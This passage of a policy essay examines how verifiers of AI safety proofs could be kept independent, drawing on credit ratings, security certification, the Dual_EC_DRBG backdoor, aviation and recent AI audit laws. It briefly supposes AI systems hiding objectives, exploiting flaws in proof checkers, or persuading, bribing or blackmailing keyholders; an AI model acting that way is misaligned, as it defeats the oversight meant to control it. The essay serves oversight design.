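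Investors used to pay for bond ratings by buying the rating agencies' manuals. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same ordinary corporate bonds from the period when Moody's charged issuers and S&P did not, and found that Moody's ratings were higher on average. When S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, the study is unusually good evidence that payment affects judgement. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India supports the same conclusion.

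In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. Moody's revenue from rating mortgage securities and similar products had grown from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006.

The ratings relied on models that gave little weight to a fall in house prices across the whole country. The effect of such an assumption is easy to calculate. Suppose a security contains ten mortgage bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and its safest slice loses money only if at least five of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is

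$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{10-k} \approx 0.00006$$

or about 1 in 16,000. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance of a national housing slump, in which each bond has a 32% chance of default, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance. Each bond still defaults 5% of the time overall, so the records for single bonds look the same. But the safest slice now loses money about once in 54 cases, roughly 300 times as often. This is the same mistake as treating storm days on the dam's river as independent.

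The rating agencies were not alone in assuming that house prices would not fall nationwide. Ben Bernanke, then the president's chief economic adviser, said in 2005 that they never had. So the later downgrades of mortgage securities don't by themselves prove that fees corrupted the agencies' models. The agencies' adjustments to the models' results are better evidence. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made out of other debts, and found that a leading agency often made the triple-A portion larger than its main model allowed. The securities with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most.

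Competition did not make ratings more reliable. As Moody's and S&P lost business to Fitch, their ratings of corporate bonds rose and became less useful for predicting defaults, according to a 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn. An issuer could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that downgrades were more common among securities rated by only one agency, which is what such shopping would produce. Griffin, Tang and Jordan Nickerson found the opposite for the triple-A slices of collateralised debt obligations. Those rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one, and they concluded that each agency had loosened its standards to match its rival. The two studies cover different securities, and both effects may have occurred. Either way, a second rating offered little protection,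 because the same customer was paying for both.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and set up an office to inspect the rating agencies every year. Congress considered having an independent board assign agencies to issuers but only required a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies. The act also exposed agencies to lawsuits if issuers quoted their ratings in offering documents. The agencies refused permission to quote them, and the market for new securities backed by car loans and similar debts briefly stopped. The Securities and Exchange Commission then suspended its requirement that offering documents for these securities include ratings.

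Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang later found that corporate bond ratings fell after the act without becoming more accurate, and that the agencies gave more false warnings. An assessor who fears lawsuits may refuse sound products as well as bad ones. An AI law that only added penalties for wrong approvals could have the same effect.

### Who pays for a security evaluation

Under the Common Criteria scheme, which had certified the chips affected by ROCA and EUCLEAK, the manufacturer also pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product. A national body licenses the laboratory, reviews its work and issues the certificate. The manufacturer can usually choose among several laboratories, and often among countries, because member countries recognise many of each other's certificates.

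In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson at the University of Cambridge examined two approved card payment terminals used in British shops. When a customer typed in a PIN, the terminal sent it to the card's chip, and for many British cards it was not encrypted. The researchers tapped the connection, in one case with little more than a bent paperclip pushed through a hole inside a compartment that anybody could open. They recorded the PIN and enough data to copy the card's magnetic stripe, and the copy would work in some foreign cash machines.

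The terminals' tamper sensors mostly worked. They guarded the secret keys inside the terminal, but the line from the card ran outside the protected area. An evaluator who checked each protection against its own requirement could honestly have approved the device. The dam's specification had a similar gap, since it protected the crest but not the town.

The Cambridge group also asked to see the evaluation reports, and the manufacturers, Visa and the British banks' trade association refused. The association described such terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, but the government body that issues British certificates had not certified them. Anderson argued that manufacturers had reason to look for the most lenient laboratory, and wrote that he knew of no British laboratory that had lost its licence. The incentives were poor and outsiders could not check the result. Because the report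 remained secret, the case doesn't show whether the laboratory bent its judgement to please a customer.

### A random-number generator with a hidden key

Encryption depends on numbers that nobody else can guess. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods for generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American secrets and breaks other people's codes. It used two published points on an elliptic curve, called P and Q, which the NSA supplied without explaining how it had chosen them.

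The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it calculates

$$s_{n+1} = x(s_n P), \qquad \text{output}_n = x(s_{n+1} Q) \text{ without its first 16 bits}$$

where x means the first coordinate of a point. An outsider who sees the output should be unable to work out s. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, recover the point s_{n+1}Q, and multiply it by d:

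$$d\,(s_{n+1}Q) = s_{n+1}(dQ) = s_{n+1}P$$

The first coordinate of the result is the generator's next secret number, so the person can predict all of its later output. No one else can feasibly find d from P and Q alone.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not claim that anyone knew d. NIST kept the generator in the standard. Users could generate their own points, but in practice products that needed government validation had to use the published ones. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people not to use the generator, dropped it from a draft in April 2014 and published the revised standard in 2015. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default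 in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product.

Someone else can also exploit a design that allows a hidden key. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2015 the company disclosed that an intruder had altered its code. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q, which would have let anyone who knew the corresponding d read encrypted traffic.

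NIST's weakness here was its dependence on the NSA's knowledge, not on a client's fees. US law encouraged that dependence by requiring NIST to consult the NSA. Outside experts who reviewed the episode in 2014 advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The 2007 warning was public, but for six years NIST lacked either the expertise or the will to act on it.

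The constants in a world model or safety specification could hide a choice in the same way. A developer who proposes 900 cubic metres a second as the largest possible inflow to a dam may know that the dam's gate rule fails at 901.

### The case for delegation

The strongest argument for delegation is that regulators cannot do the work alone. Aviation authorities around the world delegate because the people who understand a new flight-control system are mostly those who built it. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA would have had to hire thousands of specialists to replace the manufacturers' staff, and new inspectors might have missed what Boeing's own staff noticed. One Boeing representative asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, and one raised concerns in 2016 about repeated activation.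 They identified the right problems, but Boeing did not act on them.

Flying also became very safe under delegation. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. According to Claims Journal (2020), a panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the certification system was effective. It said the FAA should keep delegating but shield the representatives from pressure. JATR took no position on whether delegation is desirable, and recommended better communication within the delegation system.

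This record deserves weight, but it is weaker evidence about the scheme that approved the MAX than it seems. Most of the aircraft flying in those years were certified before the new scheme took full effect in 2009. Pilots, mechanics, airlines and air traffic controllers also deserve part of the credit. Aviation learns from its failures unusually well because investigators examine every crash and publish their findings. The two MAX crashes exposed a hidden assumption within five months, and regulators then grounded the whole fleet.

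Some of the failures would probably have happened under an independent assessor too. Public officials shared the housing assumption, and the FAA wrote the guidance on reaction times. Removing the conflict of interest would not have corrected either mistake, but it would have given somebody a reason to look for it, and evidence was available in both cases.

### The closest parallel for AI safety proofs

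| Setting | Who pays the assessor | Who chooses the assessor | Who holds the key knowledge | What exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's delegated authority | Boeing, through salaries | Boeing, with FAA approval of each person since the 2020 law | Boeing | Two crashes in five months |
| Credit ratings | The issuer | The issuer | The issuer knows the loans, the agency its model | Defaults on thousands of securities at once |
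| Common Criteria | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and the laboratory | Outside researchers |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The public | NIST, which had to consult the NSA | The NSA | Outside researchers, then a leak |

Credit rating is the closest parallel for AI safety proofs, at least for the world model. In both cases a law attaches consequences to the result of a calculation, the calculation depends on assumptions about rare events, and the company that needs the result would probably pay for the review unless the law provided otherwise. Ordinary years provide little evidence about whether the assumptions are right, and when they are wrong, many products fail together. A world model for an advanced AI system would also be so complex that honest assessors would disagree about it, which by Skreta and Veldkamp's argument gives developers more to gain from shopping for a favorable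 assessment.

The parallel is weaker for the proof checker, because anyone with a copy of a certificate can test it with another checker, while an investor could not reproduce an agency's judgement. Security evaluation is the better guide, since the danger is a hidden flaw that a motivated party can exploit. Outsiders found the flaws in the PIN terminals and the random-number generator, and they could analyse the generator only because its standard was public.

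AI regulators would also face a worse version of aviation's problem. The FAA had engineers who understood aircraft and could have grasped MCAS if somebody had described it properly. A developer of the most capable AI systems may be the only organisation able to explain how its world model works. It would also be under the same pressure as Boeing to describe a new danger as a small change to something the regulator had already approved.

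## Which bodies could accredit these components, and how could they be kept independent?

A regulator would have to rely on the developer's own account of the components unless somebody else had the authority, money and staff to examine them. Many regulated products already go through a chain of approvals meant to provide this kind of independent check. Each EU country recognises a single accreditation body, which checks that the firms certifying products are competent and impartial. This body may not make a profit or compete with those firms. American encryption products follow a similar route. A programme at NIST, the American standards institute, accredits private laboratories to test them, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart then validate them.

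### Where the three components would enter the chain

In the usual accreditation chain, most of the judgement is left to the certifiers, who each examine a few products. A safety proof would shift that judgement to whoever approves the checker, the specification and the world model. Once these are approved, a computer can test each certificate, and the certifier mainly has to confirm that the product runs the software the proof describes. A dishonest certifier can pass bad products only for its own customers, but a dishonest approval of a shared component would affect every system that uses it. Developers would therefore have more to gain from influencing those few approvals.

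These decisions also need different people, because one accreditor for all three would probably be weak in at least two of them. Accrediting a proof checker is a narrow technical task, much like approving a measuring instrument, and a national cybersecurity agency could do it. France's agency already sets rules for proofs in Coq. A specification is part of the law, so the public agency accountable for it should adopt it, not a private certifier. Accrediting a world model requires specialists in its subject, such as the meteorologists and statisticians who advise Florida's hurricane commission.

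### What exists in late 2026

No body that oversees AI appears to have a mandate to accredit any of the three components.

| Body | Powers | Who pays | Technical staff | Could it deal with formal proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified bodies | Can refuse a certificate to some high-risk systems | The company seeking approval | Each body must show its competence | Only as part of one company's evidence |
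| EU AI Office | Can demand information, test general-purpose models and impose fines | The EU budget | More than 125 staff of all kinds in 2025 | It could examine one, but no developer has to produce one |
| UK AI Security Institute | None in law; it tests models by agreement | The UK government, about £66 million a year | More than 100 in 2025 | It could study them, but cannot require or approve them |
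| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None in law; it tests models by agreement | The US government | A small team | As in the UK |
| California's verification organisations | Assess AI systems if a company invites them | Usually the company | The state will set criteria | Yes, if they propose proofs as a method |
| California's registered auditors | Check controls that state law requires | The company | Must have the necessary skills between them | Only if a state law calls for proofs |
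| Illinois's auditors | Check a developer's compliance once a year | The developer | Must show competence | Only if the developer's own framework promises proofs |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever the company agrees to | The company | No stated requirement | Only if the company wants them to |

In Europe, notified bodies will have a smaller role than their place in the chain suggests, because the AI Act lets companies do their own assessments for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers over general-purpose models. It can request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate the model, so the Office could obtain what it needed to check a proof.

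The British and American institutes have technical knowledge but no power to compel. The American institute, which is part of NIST, announced agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 for access to models before release, according to EY. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump's June executive order asked for a month of such access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month might be enough to run tests but would be short for auditing the definitions behind a new specification.

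Outside evaluators mostly study how a model behaves. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks presuppose with the access that independent evaluators normally get. The two did not match throughout in any of the seven instruments they examined most closely. Like Ammann, they argue that testing cannot rule out that a model hides an objective. They propose using existing voluntary agreements to give evaluators access to the model's internal workings. An accreditor of proofs would need that access too, at least to confirm that a certificate describes the model in use.

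### The new state laws

California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), passed in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants must describe their methods, and the agency must have procedures for suspending organizations over conflicts of interest or false statements. A company may pay its assessor market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

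Companies do not have to hire one of these organisations, and the state does not endorse any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a legal defence. By dropping it, the legislature removed much of the reason to look for a lenient assessor, but also much of the reason to hire any assessor.

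The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029 only registered auditors may check the controls that a state law requires of an AI system, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit their own work, so a firm that helped write the dam's specification could not review it. They must list what they did not examine and keep their evidence for ten years. Registration fees pay for the scheme. Registering mostly means supplying information, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors on it.

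An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. The study of credit analysts who gave inflated ratings to their future employers suggests that this was a bad change, since an auditor can still please a client during the audit and apply for a job there as soon as it ends.

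Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor has access to unredacted documents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can pursue.

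But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the state gets a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The Act also doesn't create a body to accredit the auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law relies on a profession that does not exist yet. That seems broadly right, and it would apply even more to people who can audit a specification in Lean.

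Congress might change these laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws survive. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

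### Promises by the companies

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee both. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim to hold each board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027.

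The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If those standards ever included formal specifications, the companies would write the rules for their own proofs, and a smaller competitor with a different kind of system would have no vote. Crowell & Moring adds that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

Anthropic also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match this. Embedded evaluators can see what a visitor would miss, such as the translations of a legal rule that a developer tried and dropped. The US nuclear regulator has long kept resident inspectors at power plants. It employs them itself and limits how long each may stay at one plant, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Without similar rules, evaluators at an AI company could end up like Boeing's authorized representatives, who saw the evidence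 about MCAS but worked for the company.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious role for private firms in a system they call regulatory markets. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew licences from those that failed. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments cannot write detailed technical rules fast enough, and that private regulators could attract the necessary money and talent.

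For the dams, the legislature would keep its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and each private regulator would choose its own checkers and world models. This would avoid a single shared flaw, but the government would have trouble telling a good regulator from a bad one. Suppose a lax regulator oversees 100 dams, and each has a yearly overtopping risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. If the dams fail independently, the chance of ten years without any overtopping is

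$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A strict regulator whose dams only just met the limit would have a 90% chance of the same clean record. Accident rates are a good way to judge private regulators on car crashes, which happen every day. For rare disasters, the government would have to inspect the regulators' methods, which would take the expertise that the scheme was meant to supply.

Competition could also lower standards, because the private regulators' customers are the companies they regulate. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version that would protect certified developers from lawsuits. One reader objected that the regulators would have a clear incentive to keep standards low, and that legal liability is one of the best safeguards against unforeseen dangers. Ball replied that a state could revoke a private regulator's licence, which would end the protection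 for every company that regulator had certified. He also thinks companies tend to ignore legal risks large enough to bankrupt them.

Revocation would be a strong threat if the state were willing to use it. Ball describes it as very expensive for a state and thinks this is why private regulators would take major harms seriously. The expense could equally lead the state to tolerate a poor regulator, especially one that had certified most of the industry. Another reader, who works in mortgage finance, noted that bad lending may not show up for years and that the public bodies overseeing private lenders varied greatly in competence.

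Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied the payment problem in a mathematical model of regulatory markets. They found that paying private regulators only for catching unsafe companies tends to fail, because companies adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators are looking and the regulators lose their reason to improve. They recommend that the government pay all regulators except those it finds missed something they should have caught. No government has tried this on AI.

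### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment with 473 factories.

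They left about half the factories under the old rules. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated some of the auditors' readings at the same chimneys and drains. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat checks.

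Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles from chimneys, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The factories they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall, mainly among the worst polluters. The state regulator later adopted random assignment more widely.

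This is strong evidence because the factories under the new rules were chosen at random. It also suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character, since many audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one. But Duflo and her colleagues introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

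An engineer can measure a chimney again, and a regulator could recheck every proof certificate instead of a sample. Rechecking an inflow model would require a second group of hydrologists to make their own judgement, and neither group could compare its estimate with the true risk to see who was right. The Gujarat method would therefore help least with the world model, where a convenient assumption can do the most damage, as it did in credit ratings.

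### Designs for independence

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Pooled fees, random assignment and repeat checks | Tested together in Gujarat, but not on AI |
| Open-source components | In wide use; outsiders have found serious flaws, but nobody has tested the effect on capture |
| Several approved checkers | Lean users already run more than one; no law requires it |
| Bounties for disproof | Common in software security, rare for proof checkers |
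| International peer review | Long established in accreditation and aviation, without a controlled test |

Pooled fees remove the direct financial link between a customer and its assessor. A levy of 0.1% of revenue, for example, would raise at least $500,000 a year from each company that Illinois's audit rule covers, and the accreditor could spend it without asking any of them. The industry as a whole may still have influence. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's work on new medicines, and every five years the agency negotiates the terms with them, including its review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although FDA staff disputed their data. Fixing the levy in the statute would leave less to negotiate.

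Random assignment stops a developer from picking the most lenient assessor. Suppose six assessors review a bad world model, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving it. A developer that can try all six has a 47% chance of at least one approval, while one that must accept a randomly assigned assessor has a 10% chance. If the developer may withdraw after a refusal and be assigned another assessor, three attempts raise the chance to 27%, so each refusal has to stay on record and be sent to the next assessor. Random assignment also requires enough assessors. It will achieve little if only three firms can review a world model for a frontier AI system and all three sell other services to the developers.

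Open-source components let outsiders check the accreditor's work, as researchers did with the published Dual_EC generator. Industry can still influence these components, because companies employ many of the people who understand them. Leonardo de Moura, for instance, moved to Amazon's cloud division while continuing to lead work on Lean. An accreditor would need to fund some reviewers for long enough that they didn't have to seek their next job at an AI company.

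Approving several proof checkers can weaken or strengthen the system, depending on whether developers can choose which one to use. If there are six, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, there is about a 6% chance that at least one is flawed, and a developer free to choose could pick that one. If the regulator instead runs every certificate through all six and rejects any that fails even one, the makers of the checkers have no reason to compete by being lenient.

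A bounty lets outsiders expose mistakes that an accreditor would rather ignore. Payment for a flaw in a checker could be automatic, and the law should put the money in a separate fund so that the accreditor cannot avoid embarrassment by refusing to pay. Claims against a specification or world model need a human judge, who should come from outside the body that approved it. Otherwise, a resident who shows that a permitted gate rule floods the town would be appealing to the people who overlooked the problem.

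National accreditation bodies in Europe already review each other, but countries that recognise each other's certificates have a reason to avoid criticising each other's work, and the flawed Infineon chips passed evaluations under a mutual recognition scheme. Foreign review can be more sceptical. European aviation regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's work on the original 737 MAX, but after the crashes they examined the redesigned flight controls themselves and approved the aircraft's return about two months after the FAA did.

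For AI, the most motivated foreign reviewers might come from rival states, and a rival that found a flaw in an American proof checker might keep the flaw secret and exploit it. An accreditor could reduce this risk by letting several countries test the checker before the accreditor approves it.

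## How would accredited components be updated, challenged and withdrawn?

Even a proof checker that several countries have tested may turn out to have a flaw. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report, but an accreditor approves one exact version of a program, often after months of work, so the approval doesn't cover a repaired version. If the law accepts only the approved version, developers have to keep using a checker with a known flaw. But if it accepts any repair, a hurried or dishonest one could introduce a worse flaw.

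### How FIPS 140 treats a patch

US federal agencies have this problem with encryption, because they must protect sensitive data with cryptographic modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard. According to NIST's *Process from Vendor to Validation*, after a laboratory has tested a module, two official reviewers question the laboratory about its report until they are satisfied. The module then goes on a public list.

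The cryptographic module for the programming language Go shows how long validation can take. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, it joined the queue on 20 May 2025, waited 200 days for its review to begin and finished its last round of comments in late April 2026. When its maintainers announced the certificate in Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026), a newer version was already in the queue. Reviewers were still discussing that version at the start of November.

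The programme has few reviewers. Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing laboratory, estimated that about 15 people were handling 236 modules. NIST began accepting modules under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, but had validated only 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then issued interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five because the review was less rigorous, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. The queue has since shortened, and only 12 of the 174 modules on NIST's *Modules In Process List* of 24 November 2026 were waiting for a review to begin. Lawlor had reported that NIST planned lighter reviews for simpler modules, which probably explains part of the improvement.

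A certificate covers only the versions it names, so a patched module is not validated until the laboratory has checked the patch and the reviewers have approved it. FIPS 140 long had no special procedure for patches, according to Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018). NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) describes a faster route that is now available for fixing published flaws. The laboratory confirms that the vendor changed only what the flaw required, then repeats the affected tests and some standard ones. The vendor need not meet most guidance issued since the original validation. When the reviewers approve the patch, the old version normally loses its validation, so customers who have not installed the update no longer have a validated module.

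Until then, the flawed version may still be validated while the repaired one is not. NIST sensibly advises users to patch first and revalidate quickly, but an agency that follows this advice is temporarily out of compliance.

The cost of revalidation also discourages repairs. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* reports that 324 of 415 validated modules, or 78%, had no recorded public update after validation. Peter Hesse, a reader, blames the rules, under which a vendor that changes its code may face high costs and a wait of a year or more. The figure doesn't show how many modules needed a repair, and many of the validations were recent, but Hesse is probably right about the incentive. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a 2026 draft by Celi, Calis and colleagues, acknowledges that reviews have struggled to keep pace with software releases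 and proposes automating more of the evidence.

Keeping the approved part small lets developers fix more flaws without changing approved code. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 flaws published since the release of version 3.1.2, whose encryption module is validated until March 2030. Only five appear to affect that module, so OpenSSL's developers could fix the other 52 without touching the validated code. If an accreditor approved only the kernel of a proof assistant, developers could likewise repair everything around it freely. For the five flaws that appear to affect the module, OpenSSL offers workarounds, such as not making a certain kind of signature where an attacker could be running programs in the same data centre, but these help only users who know about them.

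### Running the old and new checkers together

Proof checkers have a way out that encryption modules lack. Until reviewers have examined a repaired checker, a regulator can require every certificate to pass both the accredited version and the repaired one. If A is the set of certificates that a version accepts, then

$$A_{\text{old}} \cap A_{\text{new}} \subseteq A_{\text{old}}$$

If a certificate must pass both the old and repaired versions of a checker, a faulty repair cannot let in a false proof that the old version would have rejected. At worst, it rejects valid proofs and causes delay. The accreditor can therefore use the repair on the day it arrives, provided the two programs run separately so that neither can interfere with the other.

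### How aviation corrects a fleet

When an aviation authority finds a danger that other aircraft of the same type are likely to share, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that names the affected aircraft or parts, the correction and the deadline. Airlines can ask to use another method if it is equally safe.

In October 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down in flight, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software version. On 28 November the European regulator ordered airlines to fix the computers before the next passenger flight, which for most aircraft meant reinstalling the previous version. Airlines could first fly an aircraft to a maintenance base without passengers. About 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the fix, and airlines had corrected nearly all of them within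 days.

A recall needs a rule for when to stop using a product as well as a plan for repairing it, as the 737 MAX shows. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions on handling a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, but the order did not mention MCAS. Weeks later, the FAA estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime without a permanent fix. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash came three months after that estimate.

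### Recalling an unsound checker

If a researcher sends the accreditor a proof of False that an accredited checker accepts, the accreditor can confirm the flaw in minutes by running the checker on the proof. It should then stop accepting new certificates verified only by that checker, and warn the affected regulators and developers before publishing the details, because anyone could copy the exploit. It should send the warning quickly, since a developer's AI system may already have found the same flaw.

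Aviation authorities can reach the owner of every registered aircraft. A regulator could do the same for AI systems if each certificate listed the components it relied on. Encryption users get less help. An April 2024 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* said the authorities might tell federal departments about a flaw, but the May 2025 edition leaves this out of the procedure, so agencies may have to spot the change on the public list themselves.

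Certificates should not lapse automatically when someone finds a bug in a checker, because the regulator can recheck them all on the repaired checker and on one with different code. If there are 1,000 certificates and each takes an hour per checker, 100 computers would finish in 20 hours. If the law had required two independent checkers from the start, certificates would lapse only if they failed the recheck.

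After a checker is repaired, a certificate might fail because its proof relied on the flaw, or because the repair removed a feature that a valid proof used. The regulator can't immediately tell which, so a dangerous system should switch to its fallback in either case. The dam would switch to the simple gate schedule, while a chatbot could be switched off. Engineers must prepare the fallback in advance, and its approval should not depend on the checker that failed.

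Some withdrawals can allow continued use. FIPS 140 separates revoked modules, which nobody may cite as evidence of compliance, from historical ones, which agencies may keep using after judging the risk themselves. NIST planned to move modules validated under the older FIPS 140-2 standard to the historical list after 21 September 2026, for use in existing systems only. Historical status suits modules validated under an outdated standard, but it would be a poor response to a checker that accepts false proofs, because the systems already using that checker are in danger.

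### Why the other components are harder to correct

Running old proofs again cannot repair a faulty specification or world model. Suppose the regulator replaces M, the set of inflow patterns in the dam's model, with a larger set M′ that includes clustered storms. If S(m) means that the gate rule is safe under pattern m, then

$$\forall m \in M' : S(m) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall m \in M : S(m)$$

but the reverse does not follow. The old proof is still correct, but it covers too few storms. The operator needs a new proof and probably a new gate rule, and may have to lower the reservoir before any rule can pass.

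| What was wrong | Do the old proofs still count? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepted false proofs | Yes, if they pass the repaired checker and a second one | The regulator runs them again |
| The specification allowed too much | Only as proof of the old limits | The agency changes the rule, then developers look for new proofs |
| The specification forbade too much | Yes, because a system that meets the strict rule also meets a looser one | The agency changes the rule |
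| The world model left out real conditions | Only if they also hold in the wider model | Experts correct the model, then developers look for new proofs |

Changing a specification would also change the law, so the public would normally be able to comment first. US agencies can skip that step for good cause, such as an emergency. An AI law could let the regulator tighten a specification for a limited period before taking public comment.

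Challenges to a specification or world model also take longer to settle. If a resident brings old flood records that contradict the inflow model, somebody has to weigh them. When someone reports a flaw in an encryption module, NIST, its Canadian counterpart and the testing laboratory investigate, and the two authorities decide whether to revoke the validation, add a warning or do nothing. The laboratory knows the module well, but it may have missed the flaw in its own tests. An AI law should leave the decision to an outsider, as with bounty claims, and set a deadline for publishing the reasons.

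### When hardware enforces the rule

Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to refuse unproved code partly because an AI system might persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people who control a dangerous machine. Their voting procedure for changing the rules has the same weakness. A chip can check only digital signatures, not whether a legislature voted, so the few people who hold the signing keys could change the checker, the specification or the voting rule, and an AI system might persuade, bribe or blackmail them too.

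Chipmakers normally sign the updates for their own products, so they would hold these keys unless the law provided otherwise. A safer arrangement would split the power. Suppose seven bodies in different countries each hold a key, any five can approve a change, and each key has an independent 5% chance of theft. The chance that thieves obtain at least five is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{7-k} \approx 0.000006$$

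or about 6 in a million. If each body also has a 5% chance of being unable to sign in an emergency, the chance that fewer than five can is about 0.4%. Requiring all seven signatures would make theft even less likely, but would raise the chance of a deadlock to 30%. These figures assume independence, which would fail if all seven generated their keys with the same faulty library, as many users did in the ROCA case, or if several governments refused to sign for the same political reason.

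A mistaken rule in hardware could be very hard to fix. If the approved specification omitted the town, every chip would keep accepting the reckless gate rule until the keyholders acted. If they then installed a stricter specification that no gate rule could meet, the chips would reject all gate software while the water rose. The hardware would need an emergency mode that runs software without the usual proof, and attackers would try to trigger it. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise a similar danger in hardware that deletes its keys when it detects tampering, since an attacker could trigger the deletion to disable the machine.

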